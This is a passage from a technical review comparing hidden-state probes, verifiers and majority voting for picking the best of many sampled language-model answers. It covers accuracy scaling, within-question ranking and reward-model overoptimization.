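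Most of the accuracy gain comes early. Going from 4 samples to 16 quadruples the number of samples, as does going from 16 to 64, but on Imbue the first step added 10.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B and the second added 1.0. For Ministral-8B, the two steps added 7.8 and 3.0 points. The pattern was the same on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Across all three models and five of the six datasets, the first step added an average of 6.1 points and the second 1.5. This average leaves out the sixth dataset because accuracy there was already above 95% by 16 samples.

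With 500 test questions, a one-point change is five questions, so most of the changes between 16 and 64 samples mean little on their own. But accuracy rose in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, stayed level in one and fell in one, so the small average gain is probably real. The largest gain between 16 and 64 samples was on Imbue with the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, which went from 36.8% to 57.6% at 16 samples and 65.6% at 64. This model's correct responses were probably rarer, so its pass@n may still have been rising at 64 samples.

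Measuring from the n = 1 column also overstates the gain over not sampling at all. That column appears to be the accuracy of one response drawn at temperature 1.0, and greedy decoding would probably have done better. Part of the rise on GSM8K from 53.0% to 80.0% may only have recovered accuracy lost to the high temperature.

### How much the hidden states add

To test whether SWIFT's accuracy was high simply because its training data match the test, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus-7B, a reward model that reads only the text of a response, on the same questions and responses they had used for SWIFT. Averaged over models and sample counts, the fine-tuned version reached 63.7% on Imbue against SWIFT's 71.7%, and 51.1% on MATH against 57.5%. On GSM8K the two were nearly level, at 88.4% and 89.0%. The unmodified reward models mostly did even worse, and some became less accurate as n grew.

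The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, and heavier fine-tuning might have narrowed the difference. But a scorer with a few hundred thousand parameters matched or beat one with seven billion on the same labels, which is hard to explain unless correctness is easier to read from the hidden states than from the text.

Much of the useful information does reach the model's output scores, although someone reading only the text would not see it. Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT on the model's raw token scores alone, for use with models whose hidden states are inaccessible. It averaged 52.8% on MATH, 85.8% on GSM8K and 69.9% on AQuA-RAT. Its gains over one-sample accuracy were 60%, 82% and 87% of the full SWIFT's gains.

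The flattening after 16 samples may not be permanent. Accuracy was still rising when the training set reached 6,000 questions, so a probe trained on more questions might keep gaining from extra samples for longer. Combining SWIFT's score with that of an outside reward model also raised accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, which suggests that each detects errors the other misses. The combination did not significantly improve accuracy on MATH, where the late gains matter more because accuracy is further from 100%.

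### Training on pairs of answers to one question

SWIFT learns to label each response right or wrong, although selection requires ranking responses to the same question. Yudin trained a linear probe directly for ranking. For each response, the probe uses the mean, the standard deviation and the final-token value of the activations at eight layers, each compressed to 256 numbers, for a total of 6,144 features. If x is this list for a response, its score is s = w·x. Training takes a correct and a wrong response to the same question and minimises

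−log σ(s_correct − s_wrong)

When a linear probe is trained on pairs of correct and wrong responses to the same question, the difference between their scores is w·(x_correct − x_wrong). Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels, including one that only marks the question as easy. The probe therefore can't lower its loss by learning which questions the model tends to get right, as a probe trained on single responses can.

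On TriviaQA, with four answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at temperature 0.3, the probe reached 56.4% accuracy, compared with 51.3% for majority voting. Its pick rate was 91.2%, and Yudin reports that it recovered 58.4% of the gap between the baseline and pass@4. Dividing the probe's accuracy by its pick rate gives a pass@4 of about 61.8%. With majority voting as the baseline, the probe would have recovered about 48% of the gap. The reported 58.4% implies a baseline of about 48.8%, which could be the accuracy of a single answer.

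If 48.8% is the accuracy of a random answer from the pool, random choice would have had a pick rate of about 79%. Majority voting had a pick rate of about 83%. The probe's 91.2% is clearly better than both, but the improvement is much smaller than it looks without these baselines. At temperature 0.3 the four answers often agree, and then any choice among them gives the same result.

The result on MATH is weaker, and the probe's advantage over majority voting shrank rather than grew with more samples. With two samples, the probe beat majority voting by 2.1 points and was ahead with all three random seeds. With four, the advantage was 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0 across seeds, and was not statistically significant. Two different answers always tie in a vote, so voting over two samples is no better than choosing one at random. Agreement between samples only starts to help voting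 at three samples, which may be why the probe's advantage shrank.

Yudin also found that a probe trained on single responses could have a higher AUROC than the pairwise probe and still select worse answers. But training on pairs doesn't reliably improve selection. When Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT with a loss of the same form, it averaged 57.0% on MATH, against 57.5% with their usual loss. At n = 64, the pairwise version was 1.8 points better for Llama-3.2-3B and 4.4 points worse for Llama-3.1-8B.

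Yudin's study is a preprint on Zenodo, a repository that doesn't require peer review. It covers one model, and the advantage on TriviaQA was 5.1 points, while accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The spread was the same for both methods, so their accuracies may have risen and fallen together. If so, the advantage would be steadier than if they had varied independently.

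### TrajSelector: a small language model as the scorer

The most complete curve comes from *TrajSelector* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses a much larger scorer, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. *TrajSelector* splits each chain of reasoning into steps at blank lines and takes the hidden state at the last token of each step. The small model takes these states as input instead of text and estimates the probability that each step is right. The response's score is the average of these probabilities.

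Yu and colleagues trained their scorer on about 134,000 responses with labels only for the final answer, so each step was given the same label as its response's answer. Many of these step labels must be false, because a wrong solution can begin with several sound steps. To reduce the effect of the false labels, they added a third category where the scorer can place doubtful steps without penalty.

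They tested it on 260 problems from six mathematics contests and reported selected accuracy and pass@n. Their printed averages for pass@16 and pass@32 (62.67% and 71.83%) do not match their counts of solved problems, so the table uses averages recomputed from the counts. The baseline for the gap recovered is the accuracy at n = 1.

| n | pass@n | TrajSelector | majority voting | pick rate | gap recovered |
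|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 46.6% | 46.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 55.6% | 52.0% | 47.7% | 94% | 60% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 53.3% | 46.1% | 85% | 42% |
| 16 | 68.2% | 55.8% | 53.1% | 82% | 43% |
| 32 | 70.2% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 84% | 52% |

Selected accuracy rises at every step and shows no sign of levelling off by 32 samples. Doubling from 16 to 32 samples added three points, twice what SWIFT gained on average from a fourfold increase at a similar point. The pick rate stayed at 82–84% over that range, whereas random choice at n = 32 would have had a pick rate of about 66%. Yu and colleagues also plot results up to n = 64 and describe the improvement as consistent.

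These percentages are based on small numbers of problems. TrajSelector solved 130 problems with 16 samples and 137 with 32. Majority voting solved 111 with five samples and 108 with ten, which suggests how much these counts can move by chance. The rise from 107 problems with one sample to 137 with 32 is large enough to take seriously, but the gain of seven problems between 16 and 32 samples is too small to establish how quickly accuracy improves over that range.

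TrajSelector also has about two thousand times as many parameters as SWIFT. Its results support the claim that hidden states are a good input for a selector, but they don't show that a linear probe could produce the same curve, since a language model of this size can compare steps with one another and detect patterns that no weighted sum would capture.

### ReProbe: scoring individual steps

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, built a transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters that uses the hidden states of every token to estimate whether each reasoning step is correct. They generated about 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems and had a language model judge each step. The judge was either the larger DeepSeek-R1 or the same model that had written the solution. The transformer's step scores must be combined into one score per response, for example by taking the lowest.

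*Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026), the project page for the ACL 2026 conference version, gives results for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 87.4% with one response to 89.7% with ten on mathematics, from 89.8% to 92.0% with ten on general-knowledge questions, and from 12.4% to 15.0% with five on planning tasks. The best process reward model, a language model trained to grade steps, reached 89.2%, 91.6% and 13.1% respectively. ReProbe was trained only on mathematics, so its gains on the other tasks are evidence that the signal transfers.

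These gains are much smaller than SWIFT's. On two of the three task types, the model was already right almost 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Planning had plenty of room, but accuracy still rose by only 2.6 points. Perhaps few pools of five responses contained a correct plan, or ReProbe missed the correct plans that were there. Each task type has results for only one sample count, so they cannot show whether ReProbe's accuracy keeps rising with more samples.

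Ni and colleagues also compared how well ReProbe and a linear probe detect wrong steps. On a measure where random scores get 0.28, the linear probe got 0.51 and ReProbe got 0.60. A linear probe could therefore read most of the signal, but ReProbe's extra layers improved detection enough to be worthwhile.

ReProbe improved accuracy far more when it guided generation. In beam search, the system keeps five partial solutions, samples five continuations of each, and retains the five highest-scoring of the 25. With this search, ReProbe reached 52.7% accuracy on planning, compared with 48.3% for the best process reward model. Most of the improvement therefore comes from searching step by step, which changes the pool of responses, and the choice of scorer adds only a few points.

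### LiLaVe: a good probe that falls behind voting

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) has the least favourable curve of these studies. Its scorer, LiLaVe, uses boosted decision trees, which are small trees trained in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. LiLaVe scores the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers and averages the 80 results. On hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, the trees separated right from wrong responses better than logistic regression did.

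LiLaVe's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.93 on five mathematics benchmarks. Two verifiers built from full language models scored between 0.73 and 0.90, though they were trained on roughly fifty times as many responses. By this measure LiLaVe is one of the better probes, and its scores support the claim that hidden states contain a strong signal of correctness.

But when Piotrowski and colleagues used the probe to select among 1 to 16 responses, choosing the highest-scoring one became less accurate than majority voting at the higher sample counts. They suggest this happens because larger pools are more likely to contain a wrong response with a high score. They plotted the accuracy curves but did not publish a table of values.

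LiLaVe did best when combined with voting. In weighted majority voting, each response adds its probe score to the total for its final answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. For example, three responses that agree on an answer and score 0.5 each beat a single response that scores 0.9 for a different answer. This method was the most accurate at every sample count on all four datasets tested. Its margin over plain voting was largest on MATH. On two sets of grade-school problems, the margin was small and shrank as the number of samples grew.

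The system also uses the probe to decide when to sample more. It first generates a greedy response and returns it if the probe score is high enough. Otherwise it draws up to 256 more responses and takes a vote. On the datasets shown, this was more accurate than plain voting over a wide range of sampling budgets. None of the other studies sampled as many responses, but the vote makes the final choice, so this result doesn't show how accurate it would be to pick the highest-scoring response out of 256.

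Piotrowski and colleagues also trained probes on GSM8K responses sampled at temperature 0.6 and tested them at other temperatures. AUROC was 0.79 on greedy responses and 0.89 at temperature 1.1, and they think wrong responses are easier to detect at high temperatures. If so, some of SWIFT's gain at temperature 1.0 may have come from discarding botched responses that greedy decoding would not have produced. On simple linear equations, however, the same kind of probe did slightly worse at high temperatures.

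### What these curves leave unmeasured

The five scorers differ too much in size and in the range of n to be treated as repeated tests of one method.

| Scorer | Type | n for top-score selection |
|---|---|---|
| Yudin's probe | linear, trained on pairs | 2 and 4 |
| SWIFT | linear token scores with gates, up to 0.3 million parameters | 1, 4, 16 and 64 |
| LiLaVe | boosted decision trees | 1 to 16 |
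| ReProbe | small transformer, under 10 million parameters | 5 or 10 |
| TrajSelector | language model, 0.6 billion parameters | 1 to 32 in tables, 64 in a plot |

None of them covers top-score selection above n = 64. SWIFT gains an average of 1.5 points between 16 and 64 samples, and beyond 64 its accuracy could keep rising slowly, level off, or peak and then fall. The proofs of Dorner and colleagues imply that accuracies up to n = 64 cannot by themselves show which of these would happen.

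The other main problem is missing ceilings. Only Yu and colleagues tabulate pass@n beside selected accuracy at several sample counts, so for SWIFT, which has the best evidence for a nearly linear probe, the share of the gap recovered is known only as a minimum. This makes it hard to interpret why SWIFT's accuracy flattens after 16 samples. On AQuA-RAT, Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0% at both 16 and 64 samples, which would be excellent if pass@64 were 80% but poor if it were 98%. The higher figure is quite possible because each question has only five options, so some of 64 attempts may reach the right one through faulty reasoning. Computing pass@64 would only require grading every response in the existing pools.

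## The case that probes recognise easy questions, not correct answers

A probe can reach a high pooled AUROC just by detecting which questions the model usually gets right. If it gives high scores to every response on those questions and low scores to every response on the others, most correct responses will outscore most wrong ones, but the scores won't help choose among several responses to the same question. Researchers who think probes mostly work this way expect selected accuracy to level off early, near that of majority voting, however high the pooled AUROC is.

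*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5%. A confidence score gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the two kinds of question are equally common, its pooled AUROC is also 0.95. But all the answers to any one question tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5 and selected accuracy stays at 50% for every n, even though pass@n reaches 90% by 32 samples.

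Pooled AUROC hides the problem because hardly any of the pairs it compares come from the same question. Xi and colleagues sampled ten responses from Qwen3-14B to each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. About 73% of the responses were correct, which gives about 20 million pairs of a correct and a wrong response. Only 266 questions had both correct and wrong responses, and ten responses to one question can form at most 25 such pairs. So at most 6,650 pairs, or about one in 3,000, compare answers to the same question. If the probe ranked all of those pairs backwards, its pooled AUROC would barely change.

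### Selection on factual questions

Xi and colleagues also tested selection directly on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. In addition to TriviaQA, they used three sets of factual questions with short answers. EntityQuestions covers simple facts about people, places and other named things, NQ-open contains questions people typed into Google, and SimpleQA covers obscure facts. For each model, they trained a linear probe on TriviaQA alone, using the recipe described earlier. They then sampled up to 32 responses per question at temperature 0.6 and had a larger model grade them. To check the grader, they sampled 200 of its decisions and reviewed by hand the 34 that a text-matching check had flagged, plus 10 others. They found one clear grading error.

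For Qwen on TriviaQA, selected accuracy was 77.8% with both 16 and 32 samples, while pass@n rose from 86.0% to 87.9%. The gap between selected accuracy and pass@n grew from 2.4 points at two samples to 10.1 points at 32. Majority voting reached 76.8% with 16 samples and 77.1% with 32. Reading a different layer would not have helped much, since selected accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers.

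The table gives the results at n = 32 for both models, in percent. The gap recovered uses mean sample accuracy as its baseline.

| Model and dataset | mean sample accuracy | pass@32 | probe | majority voting | gap recovered by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 72.9 | 87.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 33% |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 44.7 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 27% |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 44.0 | 69.5 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 7% |
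| Qwen, SimpleQA | 6.6 | 24.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 4% |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 66.4 | 84.4 | 71.7 | 72.8 | 29% |
| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 36.3 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 15% |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 37.0 | 63.1 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 14% |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 6.1 | 26.2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 5% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. It is approximate because the mean sample accuracies come from a separate run with ten samples per question. They also measure sampled rather than greedy answers. If greedy decoding is more accurate than the average sample, as it often is, the probe recovers even less of the gap above a single greedy answer.

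Voting was more accurate than the probe in five of the eight cases. It led by 3.4 points for Qwen on NQ-open, but in the other seven cases the two methods were within about a point of each other. Both closed less than half of the gap between mean sample accuracy and pass@32. On SimpleQA, the sampled responses included a correct one for about a quarter of the questions, but the probe selected a correct one for only about 7% of the questions.

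The flat accuracy between 16 and 32 samples is weaker evidence than it looks. At n = 32, the size of the whole pool, the standard error from sampling could be as high as 1.6 points with 1,000 questions. SWIFT gained an average of 1.5 points when its samples quadrupled from 16 to 64. A gain that slow could easily be missed here, where the number of samples only doubles. The low share of the gap recovered is much harder to attribute to noise.

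### How well the probe ranks answers to one question

Xi and colleagues attribute these results to the probe's weak ranking of responses to the same question. They calculated the probe's within-question AUROC on every question with both right and wrong answers among its ten responses. They did the same for answer frequency, which scores a response by how many of the other responses give the same answer.

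| Model and dataset | questions with mixed results | pooled AUROC, probe | within-question AUROC, probe | within-question AUROC, answer frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 |
| Qwen, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 |
| Qwen, SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 |
| Ministral, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 |
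| Ministral, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 |
| Ministral, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 |
| Ministral, SimpleQA | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 |

Across all four datasets, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral. Answer frequency scored 0.637 and 0.669, which explains why voting did about as well as the probe. The probe does detect something about individual answers, since the 95% confidence interval for its within-question AUROC lies above 0.5 for all eight model-dataset pairs, though not far above on SimpleQA and NQ-open.

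These AUROCs also roughly predict how much of the gap above mean sample accuracy the probe should recover. By the two-sample formula given earlier, the share is 2A − 1, where A is the within-question AUROC. For Qwen this gives about 49% on TriviaQA, 40% on EntityQuestions, 17% on NQ-open and 12% on SimpleQA. The measured shares at 32 samples were lower but in the same order, at 33%, 27%, 7% and 4%. They are probably lower because a larger pool adds questions on which only one or two responses are correct, and the probe must rank responses much more accurately to pick a correct one.

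The drop from 0.948 to 0.743 doesn't prove that the probe responds only to the question. Within-question AUROC covers only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which are the ones where it was unsure. A well-remembered fact and a wild guess are easy to tell apart, but they rarely occur as answers to the same question. Even a probe that assessed only the answer would therefore probably have a lower AUROC within questions than across them. The cause of the drop makes no difference to selection, because the choice of response only matters on questions with both right and wrong responses.

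A second experiment is consistent with this diagnosis but does not prove it. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their own confidence. In one version, they replaced the score of each training response with the average score for its question, which removed all score differences between responses to the same question. The pooled AUROC of the stated confidence did not fall. For Ministral on TriviaQA, it was 0.887 with individual scores and 0.894 with averages. This is a weak test, because the training procedure favoured responses whose scores were already close to the average.

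### What the question alone predicts

If probes mostly recognise easy questions, features of the question should predict correctness almost as well as hidden states do. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a hidden-state probe with baselines that use only the prompt, including one that uses the question's category. The models answered 62% of questions correctly in the easiest category and 20% in the hardest. Over all questions, the probe was 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline. Within single categories, the difference was 3.0 points in one and −2.5 in another, which is consistent with no advantage. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, question features combined with token log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for hidden states alone.

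*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) explains how a probe can come to rely on the question. Suppose a model nearly always fails when asked about a person's field of work. A probe trained on its responses can make fewer errors by learning to recognise that topic and predicting failure every time, without any information about whether the model can recall the particular fact. A question's format, such as multiple choice or short answer, can serve as the same sort of shortcut.

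But two predictors with the same pooled AUROC may contain different information. A prompt feature has the same value for every response to a question, so it can't rank them. A hidden state read after the reasoning can vary between responses, and Xi and colleagues' intervals show that it does rank them to some extent. The comparisons with prompt features are a good reason to distrust pooled AUROC, but they can't show how well a probe would select answers.

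### A test in which difficulty cannot help

Another approach is to remove differences in difficulty from the data. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, asked two older models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b, each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions that a model got right about half the time. Recognising the question then doesn't help predict whether a response is correct. This left several thousand sentences per model, from 14 trivia sources. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for 13 sources and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each source in turn.

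Average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and layer, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of probe had been right 83% of the time on true and false statements built from templates, for example about the atomic numbers of elements. On answers to two other question sets, TruthfulQA and SQuAD 2.0, accuracy was close to chance.

In one of their examples, the probe gave a score of 0.79 to a sentence in which Llama correctly said that Roquefort is made from sheep's milk, and 0.85 to one that said cow's milk. A third sentence named sheep's milk in different words and scored only 0.49. Selecting the highest-scoring of the three would return the wrong answer. The scores of the two correct sentences differ by 0.30, while the higher of them is only 0.06 below the score of the wrong one.

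Servedio and colleagues did not measure selection, however, and their accuracy figures could understate how well the probe ranks answers. Suppose the probe scores the right and wrong answers to one question at 0.8 and 0.7, and those to another at 0.3 and 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies only two of the four answers correctly, even though it ranks the right answer higher for both questions. The training sets were also small for a network with thousands of inputs. The results support the claim that a model's own right and wrong answers are hard to tell apart once question difficulty no longer helps, but they don't include a within-question AUROC to compare with Xi and colleagues' 0.65.

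### Weak ranking can still improve a vote

Taubenfeld and colleagues measured how well confidence scores that need no trained probe rank responses to the same question. They sampled 30 responses per question from nine models, on two mathematics benchmarks and two broader reasoning benchmarks, and gave each response four scores. Two were the model's own ratings of its answer, one as either 0 or 1 and the other on a scale from 0 to 100. The third was the average probability of the response's tokens. The fourth was P(True), the probability the model assigns to the rating 1 when asked whether its response is right.

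They used the scores as weights in a vote and counted how many samples plain majority voting needed to match weighted voting with ten samples. In the table, within-question discrimination is the share of pairs, each made up of one correct and one wrong response to the same question, in which the correct response has the higher score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is measured after rescaling each score to fit the data.

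| Score | ECE | within-question discrimination | plain votes needed to match ten weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful, and the four scores ranked in the same order on usefulness as on within-question discrimination. With so few scores, the match is suggestive but not strong evidence. It supports the argument that testing a score across questions is a poor guide to how well it separates answers to one question.

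Taubenfeld and colleagues nevertheless see their results as evidence that models can judge their own answers. P(True) had a discrimination score of 62.3%, close to the 0.64 to 0.65 that Xi and colleagues found for their probes, yet using it nearly halved the number of samples needed. The two groups therefore disagree more about what the signal is good for than about how strong it is. A weak score can help in a weighted vote because it only has to shift the balance among many responses, whereas top-score selection fails if a single wrong response gets the highest score.

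Xi and colleagues saw the same difference in the version of Qwen they trained to state the probe's individual scores. With 16 samples on TriviaQA, choosing the most confident response gave 77.8% accuracy, majority voting 78.6% and confidence-weighted voting 79.1%. Weighted voting beat choosing the most confident response by 1.3 points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3), but its half-point lead over majority voting could be noise. Pass@16 was 87.2%, 8.1 points higher than weighted voting.

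### Where the evidence is thin

The only selection curves supporting this view come from one probe design, trained on one set of questions. The probe reads a single hidden state per response and is trained on responses labelled one at a time, which rewards it for recognising easy questions. The questions in the three datasets other than TriviaQA also differ from those it was trained on, so its very low recovery on NQ-open and SimpleQA may partly reflect poor transfer. The 33% and 29% on TriviaQA are therefore the fairest estimates of what this design can do. A small neural network trained on the same hidden states had almost the same pooled AUROC on TriviaQA, but pooled AUROC can't show whether it would have selected better answers.

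All the questions in the selection tests were also about recalling facts. In Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA data, about 70% of Qwen's wrong responses did not contain the correct answer anywhere in their reasoning (calculated from the paper's recall rates, which miss some paraphrases). When a model misremembers a name, there may be no trace of the error for a probe to detect, whereas a faulty derivation contains a wrong step. SWIFT's rising curves came largely from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so they don't contradict these results. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to MATH-500 mathematics problems, where its pooled AUROC was 0.864, but did not report selection there. Qwen was already right on about 94% of the responses they scored, so selection could have added little.

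Recall can't be the whole explanation, though. Yudin's probe, which was trained on pairs of answers to the same question, beat majority voting by about five points on TriviaQA with only four samples.

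## The case that heavy selection exploits a probe's errors

A larger pool gives a model more chances to produce a correct response, but also more chances to produce a wrong one that the probe scores very highly. If the model can answer the question at all, a correct response often appears within the first few samples. Wrong responses with exceptional scores may be much rarer, so the first one may not appear until much later. Researchers who stress this effect expect the accuracy of selected answers to rise, peak and then fall. The earlier formulas for top-score selection imply that accuracy can fall only if the probe's very highest scores are less reliable than slightly lower ones.

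### Flat accuracy, inflated scores and real falls

If a probe can't tell the remaining right and wrong responses apart, accuracy levels off as the number of samples grows. The extra samples waste computation but don't lower accuracy, so a plateau isn't evidence of overoptimization.

A winning score that rises faster than accuracy isn't enough to make the case either. Suppose a score is the sum of a response's true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high scores then selects equally for quality and noise, so when the winning score rises by two points, the winner's true quality rises by only one on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this case regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score overstates the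 gain, but average quality still improves with every increase in n, so this is a reason to distrust the score but not to stop sampling.

Accuracy has really fallen if it is lower at a larger n on the same questions, by more than noise could explain. Gao and colleagues think the falls they observed come mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses unlike those in the scorer's training data. For example, a scorer may have learned that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones.

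### The falls that made the argument famous

The classic evidence comes from language models that score text, not from probes, and those models are now several generations old. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, used one 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to write solutions and a second model of the same size, the verifier, to estimate whether each was correct. The verifier was trained on 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled by their final answers. On test problems, accuracy rose as the number of sampled solutions grew to 400, then started to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger samples had begun to include solutions that fool the verifier. They plot the fall but don't state its size.

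A mistake that the model makes once in 400 attempts at a problem would usually be missing from that problem's 100 training solutions, so the verifier may have had little chance to learn about the errors it missed. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large solution-writing model with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, and they suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the work. A linear probe could have the same weakness.

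Gao and colleagues measured the whole rise and fall. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then used each imitation to pick the best of n responses and recorded the gold score of the winner. The gain over ordinary sampling fitted the form

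gain = d(α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the distribution of selected responses has moved from ordinary sampling, in units called nats. The constants α and β depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000 samples.

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. But for large n the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so past the peak the gain falls very slowly as n increases. The table applies the formula to an invented scorer whose gain peaks at n = 64.

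| n | KL divergence (nats) | share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 69% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 400 | 4.99 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 87% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 40% |

If accuracy followed this curve and the peak gain were ten points, going from 64 samples to 1,000 would lower accuracy by only 1.3 points. An experiment with 500 questions could easily miss a drop that small.

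Accuracy needn't follow this formula, which describes the gold model's score. That score has no lower limit, whereas accuracy can't drop below zero. The formula's constants also varied with the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally reduced the decline in the gold model's score. Comparing a linear probe with these reward models by number of weights is misleading. The probe has far fewer weights than even the smallest of them, but it reads features that a model with billions of parameters has already computed.

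### Unit tests and the cost of a wrong answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, report that the best number of attempts is often below 10. This number maximizes a score that penalizes wrong answers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy falls that early. They had models write programs for HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and accepted the first program that passed the benchmark's own unit tests. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed whether the program was correct. A correct program earned one point, an accepted but wrong program lost c points, and the score was zero if no program passed.

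With a four-point penalty for a wrong program, the score peaked at a limit of five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. The early peak comes from the penalty, because without it the score is plain accuracy, and allowing more attempts can't lower accuracy under accept/reject selection.

More attempts can reduce the score because problems differ in difficulty. In an invented benchmark, half the problems are easy and half are hard. On an easy problem, each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a correct program that passes, and wrong programs never pass. On a hard problem, 2% of attempts are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass. Let c = 1.

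| attempts allowed | accuracy | average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 10 | 57% | 0.30 |
| no limit | 60% | 0.20 |

By the second attempt, the model has solved nearly all the easy problems. Further attempts go mostly to hard ones, where four out of five accepted programs are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar split between easy and hard tasks in their data. The share of wrong programs grew sharply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for the Code Llama models.

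This early optimum doesn't carry over to a probe that must always return an answer. Every question then ends in a correct answer or a wrong one, so the average score is accuracy − c(1 − accuracy), which peaks at the same n as accuracy whatever the penalty c.

### Reward models and a probe on the same responses

Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT alongside six published reward models that read only text. One of the six, Math-Shepherd-7B, lost accuracy on the Imbue code questions as n grew. The table gives accuracy in percent and includes another of the six, Eurus-7B, both as published and as fine-tuned on SWIFT's training data.

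| Task and answering model | Scorer | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbue code, Llama-3.1-8B | Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.6 | 60.6 | 60.0 | 55.8 |
| Imbue code, Llama-3.1-8B | SWIFT | 47.6 | 74.0 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd-7B | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | SWIFT | 53.0 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | Eurus-7B | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
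| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | fine-tuned Eurus-7B | 56.6 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 71.0 |
| AQuA-RAT, Ministral-8B | SWIFT | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

On the code questions, Math-Shepherd's accuracy at n = 64 was 4.8 points below its peak, a loss of 24 of the 500 questions, but still eight points above the accuracy of a single sample. On GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, accuracy fell much further, to well below that of a single sample. On CoinFlip, a symbolic reasoning task, selecting Llama-3.1-8B's responses with Math-Shepherd gave 62.4% accuracy at n = 4 and 15.2% at n = 64. Severe overoptimization can therefore happen within 64 samples.

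Scorers that read only text can also hold up as n grows. On the same code questions, the other five published reward models all became more accurate from 4 to 64 samples. The two Eurus rows suggest that training data, rather than access to hidden states, may explain why some scorers hold up. Both versions read only text, but the original selected worse answers as n grew, while the fine-tuned version stayed level at about 71%. The main difference was that the fine-tuned version, like SWIFT, was trained on responses from the same model to the same kind of question.

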